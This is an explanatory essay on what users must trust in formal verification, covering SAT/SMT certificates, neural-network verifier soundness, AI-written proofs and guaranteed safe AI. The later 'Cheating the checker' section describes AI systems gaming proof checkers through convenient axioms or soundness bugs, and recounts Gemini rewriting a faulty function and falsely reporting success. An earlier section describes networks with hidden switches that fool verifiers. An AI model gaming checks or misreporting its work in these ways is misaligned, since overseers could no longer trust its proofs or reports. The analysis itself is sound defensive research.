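A proof kernel can be small because it only checks proofs that other programs find. Many verification tools do not separate finding from checking. An automatic solver searches for an answer, and its users accept the result without seeing a proof. The whole solver, a large program that changes often, is then part of the trusted base.

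The simplest of these solvers are SAT solvers, which take a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", and decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also prints the assignment, which anyone can check. An "unsatisfiable" result comes with no assignment to check, and with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ to rule out. Verification usually depends on an "unsatisfiable" result, because engineers use the solver to search for a counterexample and hope that none exists.

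### A certificate for three clauses

No choice of x and y satisfies these three clauses:

```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x
```

A solver can record why by adding clauses that follow from earlier ones, until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. In a format called LRAT, each step also lists the earlier clauses that justify it:

```
4.  x          from 1, 2
5.  (empty)    from 4, 3
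```

To check step 4, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which contradicts clause 2, so x must be true. In step 5, clause 4 makes x true and clause 3 makes it false. The checker never has to search, so it can be short enough to verify. According to *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024), the SAT Competition has required certificates in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013 because solvers' negative answers were otherwise unreliable.

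A short checker can still be wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tested lrat-check, which comes with the widely used checker drat-trim. He gave it the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y", which are satisfied whenever y is true, and a certificate consisting only of the empty clause, with no justification. Lrat-check accepted the certificate. Drat-trim itself read −010 as −8, because it parsed the leading zero as a sign of base eight, and so found a contradiction between "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false".

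The proof that the checker cake_lpr is correct extends to its machine code, because it was compiled with CakeML's verified compiler. Users don't have to trust the solver, because if a bug makes it wrongly answer "unsatisfiable", cake_lpr rejects its certificate. They still have to trust the proof assistant used to verify cake_lpr, the model of the processor, the hardware and the formula they gave the solver.

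Philipp had AI agents write another verified checker, which was about eight times faster than cake_lpr on 29 certificates. But its guarantee covers only the Rust source code, so users also have to trust the Rust compiler.

### A proof of almost 200 terabytes

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple, because 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) used SAT solvers to show that no such colouring exists.

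The formula has a variable for each number that occurs in a triple, and the variable is true if the number is red. Each triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one number to be red and the other requires at least one to be blue. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that a suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer can check the colouring in a moment. Proving that no colouring exists up to 7,825 took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof filled almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the proof.

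*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second run of the proof, this time with a formally verified checker. Solving the problem took 508 days of processor time, and converting the proof into a format with justifications took 871. Checking it, though mechanical, took 2,608 days, about five times as long as solving. Verified checkers have since become much faster. On large certificates, Philipp's checker is as fast as the fastest unverified one when each uses a single thread.

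None of these checks covers the encoding. If the program that wrote the formula had wrongly included 4, 5 and 6 as a triple, the formula might have been unsatisfiable only because of that error, and every checker would still have accepted the certificate. That program can be a few lines long for this problem, but it is large when the formula encodes whether a piece of software is correct.

### From a Rust function to a question for Z3

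Dafny, F* and Verus are verifiers of this kind. Programmers write specifications alongside their code, and the verifier turns both into questions for an SMT solver, usually Z3. In Verus, which checks Rust code, the repaired midpoint calculation from binary search could look like this:

```
fn midpoint(low: u32, high: u32) -> (mid: u32)
    requires low <= high,
    ensures  low <= mid <= high,
{
    low + (high - low) / 2
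}
```

The table shows the function's path to Z3 and on to machine code. A verification condition is a formula that, if always true, guarantees that no assertion in the program can fail.

| Step | Result for `midpoint` | Usual practice | In Philipp's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer writes the specification | The `requires` and `ensures` lines | Trusted | Trusted |
| Verus's front end translates the function into a simpler language, AIR | Assume 0 ≤ low ≤ high < 2³²; assert that nothing overflows and that low ≤ mid ≤ high | Trusted | Trusted |
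| Verus forms the verification condition and writes its negation as a query | Can any low and high satisfy the assumption and break an assertion? | Trusted | Checked for each query |
| Z3 answers the query | "Unsatisfiable", so Verus reports success | Trusted | Checked with a certificate |
| The Rust compiler translates the function | Machine code | Trusted | Trusted |

If the programmer had written (low + high) / 2, Z3 could have found a counterexample in which low and high are both 2³¹. Their sum is 2³², one more than the largest unsigned 32-bit integer.

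Dafny and F* have similar chains, with their own translators and compilers. The developers of ARMOR, a verified program for checking security certificates, chose the proof assistant Agda partly to avoid trusting an SMT solver.

### Wrong answers from Z3, Dafny and Verus

Researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in SMT solvers by fuzzing, most of them in Z3. Philipp found another in Z3's reasoning about finite sets. He asked Z3 for a set that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members in its union with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" with its default settings.

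Other researchers have fuzzed the verifiers themselves. For *Testing Dafny* (2022), Irfan and colleagues generated random Dafny programs with known correct verdicts and found bugs in both the verifier and the compilers. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) proposes connecting Dafny to CakeML's verified compiler to address the compiler bugs.

The version of Verus that Philipp used had three known soundness bugs in its front end. With each bug, an ordinary program could prove a false statement. One bug made Verus treat two different bit-shift expressions as equal. Checking Z3's answer would not have helped, because the query Verus sent to Z3 really was unsatisfiable.

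It is unclear how much harm such bugs do. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports fuzzing that led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, an analyser for C, and exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that chip designers rely on before approving a design. Yet the researcher describing this work is "not fully sold on the dangers" of bugs in verification tools. One good reason for doubt is that none of the Z3 bugs Philipp found could affect the queries in his study; for example, Verus's queries never involve finite sets. As with soundness bugs in Lean and Rocq, the danger is greater when someone deliberately tries to get a false result accepted.

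### Certificates for SMT solvers

An SMT certificate has to justify more than a SAT certificate, because the solver also reasons about numbers, functions and data types, and rewrites the formula before it starts. Some of these justifications are simple to check. Suppose a solver claims that these three conditions cannot all hold:

2a + b ≤ 6,  a ≥ 2,  b ≥ 3

Its certificate can consist of the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. Twice the second condition plus the third gives 2a + b ≥ 7, which contradicts the first. The checker only has to multiply and add, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers.

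Several projects already check SMT proofs. The checker Carcara is fast but unverified, and it skips some steps, while lean-smt rebuilds the cvc5 solver's proofs inside Lean. Philipp extended Z3 to write a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer. If Z3 cannot justify a step, it leaves a marked hole, which the checkers always reject. A second tool recalculates the verification condition from the AIR code and compares it with the query that Verus sent.

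He tried this on 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, and every query passed. Checking took 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus took to verify the packages. Seventeen of the packages were small examples and the other three were his own checkers, so the trial does not show how well the method works on other people's code.

Relying on the Rust checkers alone would be circular, because Verus used Z3 to verify them. Philipp's system also has earlier checkers, which came from Isabelle definitions and proofs that do not rely on Z3. The agents wrote the Rust checkers later for speed. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the queries. The remaining 16 concerned individual bits and went through a separate chain of Isabelle-based tools.

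AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications. The agents' own tests passed despite a serious fault in the system. Two of the trusted programs read an unusual symbol differently, and when a reviewer constructed a query containing that symbol, the system certified a false result. The agents fixed this and compared the two programs on two million generated inputs.

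A solver can also produce a valid certificate for the wrong query. SMT queries may contain temporary assumptions that the solver should later drop. Sundance, a new solver that produces certificates, ignored the commands for dropping them. When Philipp temporarily assumed x = 1, dropped the assumption and then required x = 2, Sundance returned "unsatisfiable". It produced a valid proof that x cannot equal both 1 and 2, and his verified SAT checker accepted it. A checker therefore has to read the original query instead of relying on the solver's version.

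### Robustness around one input

A neural network that classifies images gives each possible class a score and picks the class with the highest score. A change to the image that is too small for a person to notice can sometimes make the network pick a different class. Neural-network verifiers try to prove that no small change to a given image can do this.

Let f(x) be the network's list of scores for an input x, and let c be the winning class for a particular input x*. The network is locally robust at x* with radius ε if

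for every x whose entries each differ from those of x* by at most ε, and every class i other than c, f_c(x) > f_i(x).

This property is much narrower than the bounds on harm that some researchers hope to prove for whole AI systems. It covers only inputs near one given input, and a network can satisfy it while giving the same wrong answer for all of them.

Take a network with one input, two neurons and two classes, A and B. Each neuron outputs 0 if its sum is negative. Let g be A's score minus B's:

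h₁ = max(0, x + 1)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
g = h₁ − 2h₂ − 1

At x* = 1, g is 1, so A wins. For ε = 0.5, a verifier has to show that g is positive for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. A quick method calculates a range for each neuron. h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so g is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too weak, because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which never occur for the same x.

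The verifier can then split the problem at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on:

- If x is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and g = x, which is at least 0.5.
- If x is at least 1, g = (x + 1) − 2(x − 1) − 1 = 2 − x, which is also at least 0.5.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so exact verification of large neural networks can take impractically long. A complete verifier always determines whether a property holds if it has enough time, while an incomplete one may answer "unknown".

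### When the proof is about real numbers

Both calculations used exact arithmetic, but networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. A second network with two neurons shows what can go wrong:

h₁ = max(0, x + 2²⁴)
h₂ = max(0, 2²⁴)
g = (h₁ − h₂) − 0.5

In exact arithmetic, g = x − 0.5. For x* = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, g lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so A always wins. In the common 32-bit format, however, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. Adding any input in the range to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, so g becomes −0.5 and B always wins. The robustness proof is valid for the real-number model, but its conclusion is false for the network that runs, just as the binary search proof held for mathematical integers but not for machine integers.

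Researchers first showed how to exploit such errors in 2020 and 2021. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks for which the verifier gave wrong answers because of rounding in its optimisation program, which also uses floating-point arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained networks without changing them. They used a complete verifier called MIPVerify and image classifiers running in PyTorch, a popular software framework:

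1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just reported the network as robust there. Reducing the brightness by less than another ten-millionth would have changed the answer.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the permitted range that came closest to changing the class.
3. They made random changes to that image of up to two ten-millionths per pixel, staying within the range, until the running network misclassified it.

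This worked for each of the five PyTorch calculation methods they tried, though each method needed its own images, because the methods round differently.

The attack gives little practical advantage against a network that someone else trained, since MIPVerify would not have reported robustness for a very slightly darker image anyway. An attacker who supplies the network can do much more by choosing weights that make rounding errors large, as in the example with 2²⁴. Jia and Rinard consider this scenario realistic when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

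Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extended the objection to verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The results of these verifiers hold for the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness and prove that it does not guarantee practical soundness, which requires the results to hold for the network as it runs.

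The order of operations is one reason. With 64-bit floating-point numbers and rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. The rearranged sum 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

An attacker can use such a sum as a hidden switch. The sum gives 1 in the verifier's model, where the network behaves well, but 0 on the target computer, where it turns on different behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks with switches that respond to the precision or order of calculations, and the attack worked against every verifier they tested. The attacker has to control the weights and know enough about the computer that will run the network. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not stop the attack unless the running network used exact arithmetic too.

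One remedy is to run networks in integer or fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding is easier to bound. Another is to verify the floating-point program itself, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

### Counting wrong answers in a competition

In the annual VNN-COMP competition, neural-network verifiers attempt the same problems. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample that one of them supplied.

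In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) scored the results twice because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The first scoring required an exact violation, while the second also accepted near misses of up to a millionth. The table shows the tools' wrong answers in the main track, including cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply one.

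| Tool | Exact violation required | Near misses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The second scoring has 433 more wrong answers and 433 fewer correct proofs. In each case, one tool claimed to have proved the property and another had a borderline counterexample. Most of the wrong answers in the second column therefore depend on how the organisers treated a difference of a millionth.

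The 2026 rules are meant to separate such cases from real mistakes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If the network's output then misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none. The organisers run every counterexample with the same fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that this software also rounds, so the result for a borderline case may not hold elsewhere.

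Comparing tools cannot expose a mistake that they all make, so some VNN-COMP problems have known answers. For one set, Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas and turned each into a neural network. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains only networks with counterexamples that common search methods tend to miss, so a tool that claims a proof probably has a bug.

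Kaulen and colleagues list certificates for the properties a verifier proves as a longer-term goal. Such certificates could remove the verifier's search from the trusted base, as certificates did for SAT solvers. But a certificate for a network modeled in real-number arithmetic would not cover the rounding that occurs when the network runs.

### What users trust, and what it costs

The table is ordered from the smallest trusted base to the weakest evidence, but a method lower down can catch faults that a higher one misses. For example, a test of a neural network covers only one input, but if it runs on the same system as the deployed network, it uses the same arithmetic.

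| Evidence | What has to be right | Cost | Usual scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof rechecked by independent proof kernels | The statement, the logic, the formal model and at least one of the kernels | Someone, or an AI system, has to find a complete proof | Mathematical libraries; operating-system kernels and compilers of around 10,000 lines |
| SAT certificate accepted by a verified checker | The encoding, the checker's own proof and, for most checkers, the compiler that built it | Often similar to solving; five times as much in the rechecked triples proof | Usually up to gigabytes; hundreds of terabytes in the triples proof |
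| SMT certificates for a program verifier's queries | The specification, the verifier's front end, the certificate checkers and the program's compiler | About as much time again as verification | 20 Rust packages in Philipp's trial |
| Dafny, F* or Verus with uncertified solver answers | The specification, the whole verifier, Z3 and the program's compiler | Programmers write specifications and guide the proof | Libraries with up to hundreds of thousands of lines of code and proof |
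| Neural-network verifier without certificates | The property, the verifier and its arithmetic, and the match between real-number and running networks | Usually seconds to minutes for each input | The neighbourhood of one input, in networks from 300 neurons to image classifiers with about 20 layers |
| Tests and fuzzing | The method for judging each result, and the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones | Little for each test | Programs and networks of any size |

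## Accepting AI-written code and mathematics only with a proof

A SAT solver can be large, unreliable or even malicious without misleading anyone, as long as a verified checker has to accept its certificate first. Some researchers propose to treat AI systems the same way:

1. People write a specification of what they need.
2. An AI system that nobody has to trust returns a program or a mathematical result, together with a proof that it meets the specification.
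3. A checker accepts or rejects the proof.
4. People use the output only if the checker accepts it.

The idea is older than today's AI systems. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula considered a computer that must run a stranger's program, such as a filter for network packets inside an operating-system kernel. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that the filter may read only the packet and write only to its own memory. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer works out from the program which formula must be true, and checks that the proof establishes it. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe.

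Necula's policy could stay the same for every program, because it only ruled out damage. People who ask an AI system for a program want it to do a particular job, so they need a new specification each time.

Requiring a proof removes the AI system's skill and intentions from the trusted base. If the proof is valid, it does not matter whether the system guessed, misunderstood the task or meant harm. The specification, the formal model, the checker, the compiler and the hardware remain in the trusted base. The specification also has to be tighter than it would for a human programmer, who usually knows what the customer meant and writes that even when the specification is careless. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept may first find a program that meets the specification but does not do what the customer wanted.

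### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and writes this specification:

```
ordered:      if position i comes before position j,
              then output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no two positions to compare, and a correct checker has to accept it. A second requirement excludes this program:

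```
permutation:  every value occurs exactly as often
              in the output as in the input
```

For the input 3, 1, 3, the empty list now fails, because 3 occurs twice in the input and never in the output. The weaker wording "the output has the same length" would allow 0, 0, 0, and "the same values occur" would allow 1, 3, which is missing a 3. Together, the two requirements allow only one output, which lists the smallest value as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

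This settles what the function returns but not how long it takes. A program could try every order of the list until it found a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so a computer that tried a billion per second could need 77 years. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,006 programming problems with formal specifications, leaves speed out of the specifications and enforces it with tests that each have a one-second limit.

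A function that meets the two requirements could also leak information. Unless the programming language prevents it, the function could send the list to someone else before returning it, and its running time could reveal something about the values. If the function sorts invoices by date, the specification doesn't fix the order of invoices with the same date. Five such invoices have 120 possible orders, so a malicious author could hide nearly seven bits of information in the output. Requiring ties to keep their original order would prevent this last kind of leak.

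### How often AI systems succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave AI models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. Counting a task as solved if any of the models succeeded, they solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Dafny was easier partly because its integers have no maximum, whereas a Verus proof has to deal with overflow. Dafny's higher score therefore came partly from modeling the machine less closely.

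Results on VeriContest changed a lot during 2026. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and nine other models. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues later gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specifications and code and asked only for proofs (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026).

| Task | Model and attempts | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code from a description | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 97.5% | Xie and colleagues |
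| Write the specification | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 57.2% | Xie and colleagues |
| Prove given code correct in Verus | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 13.8% | Xie and colleagues |
| The same, for a sample of 200 problems | GPT-5.5, up to ten rounds of repair | 48.5% | Xie and colleagues |
| The same, for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs | Claude Opus 5.5, up to ten attempts | 98% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
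| Prove given code correct in Lean | Claude Opus 5.5, up to 40 official checks | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| Write specification, code and proof | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 6.8% | Xie and colleagues |

The Lean proofs covered 1,325 theorems and cost $1,792 in all, with a median of 3.4 minutes per proof. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company that uses the same verifier on customers' code, so they have an interest in the result. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have seen them in training, but there were no existing Lean proofs of these theorems for it to copy.

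The perfect score applies to Lean translations of the Rust programs. In 19,555 test runs covering 105 problems, the translations and the originals always gave the same output. For 27 problems, the team first had to rewrite the code or part of the specification. In one case, it replaced a floating-point square root with an integer one because the translator had no model of floating-point numbers. The team also restated all the specifications in its own notation. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restatements. For most of the others, the team relied on an AI agent's reviews, some of which covered only samples.

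### Specifications written by AI systems

Proofs about small programs have become easy to produce, so it is tempting to let the AI system write the specification too. The trusted base then includes the system's skill and intentions again.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a high acceptance rate can mean little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool then translates it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, the part of a Dafny specification that describes the result. Dafny checked properties such as whether these programs stop, but not whether they return the right answer. The examples in the prompt had no `ensures` clauses either, so the model may have copied their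 form.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof does not refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another. Faulty tests or translation errors could explain some of these failures, but a weak specification alone can let an incorrect program pass verification. In their example, a program must find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification. A correct program can also have a wrong specification. Of 1,316 verified programs that passed their tests on the VeriContest problems, only 535 also passed VeriContest's checks of the specification.

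A specification can be too weak and too narrow at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written specification for a function that should swap upper and lower case and leave other characters unchanged. It requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it. The specification also excludes inputs such as "+", which the function is supposed to accept, so the proof doesn't cover them.

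Seeing faulty code can mislead a model that is writing a specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that let incorrect programs pass verification. Of those GPT-5.5 wrote, 81.8% had copied the program's mistake, and the rest were too weak. Incorrect programs failed verification, as they should, much more often than they passed. The passes are still a good reason to write the specification before the code, or at least to hide the code from whoever writes the specification.

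Testing can find many weak specifications. Xie and colleagues built a tool that turns the required relation between input and output into a program, then runs it on outputs known to be wrong. If the program accepts one, the specification is incomplete. In the sorting example, the first specification accepts the empty list as an output for 3, 1, 3, so a single test exposes it. The tool found 60 incomplete specifications in VeriContest, although its construction had included human review. One, for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

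*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports the same experience with Claude Opus 4.5: Dafny accepted its overly weak specifications, but the tests exposed them. These tests catch only the kinds of wrong output that someone has listed. Xie and colleagues' tool also could not convert 15% of the specifications, such as those about infinitely many values, so a person has to read them. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends in general that a person check the specification and leave the verifier to check the answer against it.

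### "AI output cannot compromise soundness"

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied the procedure to cryptographic code used in blockchain systems. Tools translated Rust functions into Lean, engineers wrote specifications, and engineers and AI provers wrote the proofs. Because Lean's proof kernel rechecks every proof, Klaus et al. claim that "AI output cannot compromise soundness".

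The claim is right for an AI prover that merely makes mistakes, but for one that tries to cheat, it needs exceptions for soundness bugs and for metaprograms that bypass the proof kernel. Both were found in Lean in 2026. Checking a proof can also depend on more than the kernel. One of the eight verified targets, a 32-bit addition, relies on the tactic `bv_decide`, which uses native evaluation. Serbanuta and colleagues reject any proof that uses this tactic.

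The larger limitation is that soundness concerns only the step from the Lean translation to the theorem. One Rust function decides how far to shrink some data in each round of a calculation. The AI prover Aleph proved that this amount never exceeds a set maximum and, in rounds with no further input to come, never exceeds the distance to the final size. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems without ever shrinking the data. Four other theorems about the function were still unproved placeholders when the paper appeared.

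The translation tools could not handle another function because it was written for many number types, so the team wrote and verified a simpler version for one type. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but nobody can prove this in Lean until the tools can translate the original.

In this project, people still had to find the loop invariants. Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 found them by itself for the VeriContest programs. A model can safely do this work because an incorrect invariant makes the proof fail. Klaus and colleagues also left the specifications and the choice of axioms to people, and a mistake in either can let a proof succeed when it should fail.

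### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Some mathematical specifications fit on one line, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof, which Claude agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib. People sometimes suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the statement of the theorem. In an earlier test, described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a person had to guide Claude as a "project manager".

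The agents divided the proof into 29,511 theorems and usually checked one another's statements before proving them. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The correctness of the result didn't depend on these reviews, because a false statement has no valid proof. Missing the error would only have wasted time. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof couldn't weaken the final theorem either, because that theorem is stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers.

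The platform the agents used checked each proof separately, assuming that the theorems cited in the proof were true. That check alone would have allowed two theorems to be proved from each other. The team therefore rebuilt everything as a single project and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator and nanoda then accepted the proof. Anyone can repeat the build, which takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

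These checks support the final theorem, but within the proof Claude established only restricted versions of results by Ribet, Mazur and others. The project warns in its documentation against citing these as the general theorems. The proof is also hard to learn from because the team published the files without comments. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, expects such techniques to allow rigorous checking of AI-generated mathematics and to reduce referees' work.

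OpenAI has released AI-written mathematics on a larger scale, but without requiring a Lean proof for every result. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the results without them. Under the strict procedure, readers would treat those results as unproved until someone had checked them.

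Even a manuscript with a Lean proof needs a reader who can compare the Lean theorem with the claim in the text. This is harder for new research than for Fermat's Last Theorem. A theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, depends on definitions of a solution and of smoothness, and a mistake in either definition could make the theorem easy to prove or irrelevant. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that people no longer need to write Lean because AI can generate it. They still have to answer Pollack's second question, "What theorem is it?"

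### Cheating the checker

The essay "Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs" argues that proof assistants were built for honest users and are not adversarially robust. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may look for the easiest way to satisfy the checker. The essay describes how it could add a convenient axiom or use a built-in way around the rules, such as a command in the proof assistant ACL2 that makes the user responsible for soundness. The essay uses this command to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. The system could also exploit a soundness bug. The public bug list of Agda, another proof assistant, contained 83 entries for proofs of False, nine of them still open.

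An AI could also prove the wrong thing. In an example from the essay, an early version of Gemini was given a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked to write a test for it. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, tested its own version and reported success.

Defenders replied in the comments that these weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, and that proof assistants are much closer to withstanding attack than other systems. One wrote that Lean's proof kernel had no known holes, but the bugs of 2026 have since made that claim out of date. Comparator, which the same discussion mentions, now guards Lean against extra axioms and hostile metaprograms, so the defenders have the stronger argument about those two kinds of attack.

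Another commenter suggested writing software directly in Lean, which avoids translation errors. Claude wrote lean-zip this way, but there were still bugs in its unproved code and in Lean's runtime.

A better checker cannot stop an AI system from proving a theorem that its user has misread. For this reason, one defender writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that the only mistakes in them are his own, which he hopes are random. An AI system could still find and exploit such a mistake, but it could not plant one where it would be useful. The essay, written by researchers who continue to work on AI-written proofs, largely supports this view and lists better ways to obtain and validate specifications among the field's main needs.

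### Outputs without a specification

This approach requires someone to specify mathematically which outputs are acceptable. Two requirements are enough to specify a sorting function, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for much of what people ask of AI systems.

In medical advice, for example, a proof can show that a program never recommends more than a stated dose per kilogram of body weight. But whether a patient should take the drug at all depends on her history, what she has not mentioned and what she will do with the advice. A specification would have to define good advice for every such case, and doctors who agree on the facts can still disagree about what good advice is.

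The harm from persuasion lies in its effect on the reader. A message can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, and the same words may inform one reader and manipulate another. A rule about the text alone cannot distinguish these cases, and a rule about its effects would need a formal model of the reader's mind. This matters even when an AI system returns verified code, because it will often add a plain-English summary. If the summary describes the function as sorting a list but the theorem guarantees only that the output is ordered, a user who reads only the summary is trusting the AI system rather than the proof.

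Proving that an AI model only ever gives acceptable outputs would remove the need to judge each one, but *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls proofs about the learned model a "nonstarter" because of the work they require. In one research project, that work grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width, even for a toy problem and a toy model. A method that required less work would still need a definition of an acceptable output.

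Some plans are easier to verify than others. A railway timetable can come with a proof that no two trains are due on the same stretch of track at the same time. The results of an open-ended plan, such as a strategy for doubling a company's profits, depend on how customers, competitors and governments respond. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out a gap between what a system's implementation does and what happens in reality. For a sorting function, that gap comes mostly from the compiler and the hardware. For a business strategy, it comes partly from the behaviour of everyone the plan affects, so a proof that the plan is safe would need a formal model of how they will act.

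## Guaranteed safe AI: proving bounds on harm in the physical world

Some researchers want to build such formal models anyway, and to let powerful AI systems act in the physical world only within limits proved from them. The boldest version of this proposal is Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that people could put machine-checked proofs between AI systems and anything dangerous, because no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

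Necula's proof-carrying code protected a computer from untrusted programs. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to machines that act on the physical world. Secure hardware inside a drone, a computer chip or a DNA synthesizer would check a proof before each action and block any action without a valid one. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to design and spread a virus, the chips would run only certified programs, the synthesizer would make only sequences proved safe, and the drones would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover the necessary algorithms but not to run them, because they consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. Other AI tools would turn the algorithms into ordinary code with a proof.

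They also argue that this is probably the only path to safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem (distinct from his incompleteness theorems), anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a hostile AI may find. This is right in principle for a machine that the axioms describe completely, because checking every state would produce either a violation or a proof. But the proof could be far too long to find, so failing to find one does not show that the machine is unsafe. And the harm a DNA synthesizer can do depends on the people its products might infect, and nobody has axioms that describe those people.

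*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a broader and more cautious framework. A guarantee in this framework can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

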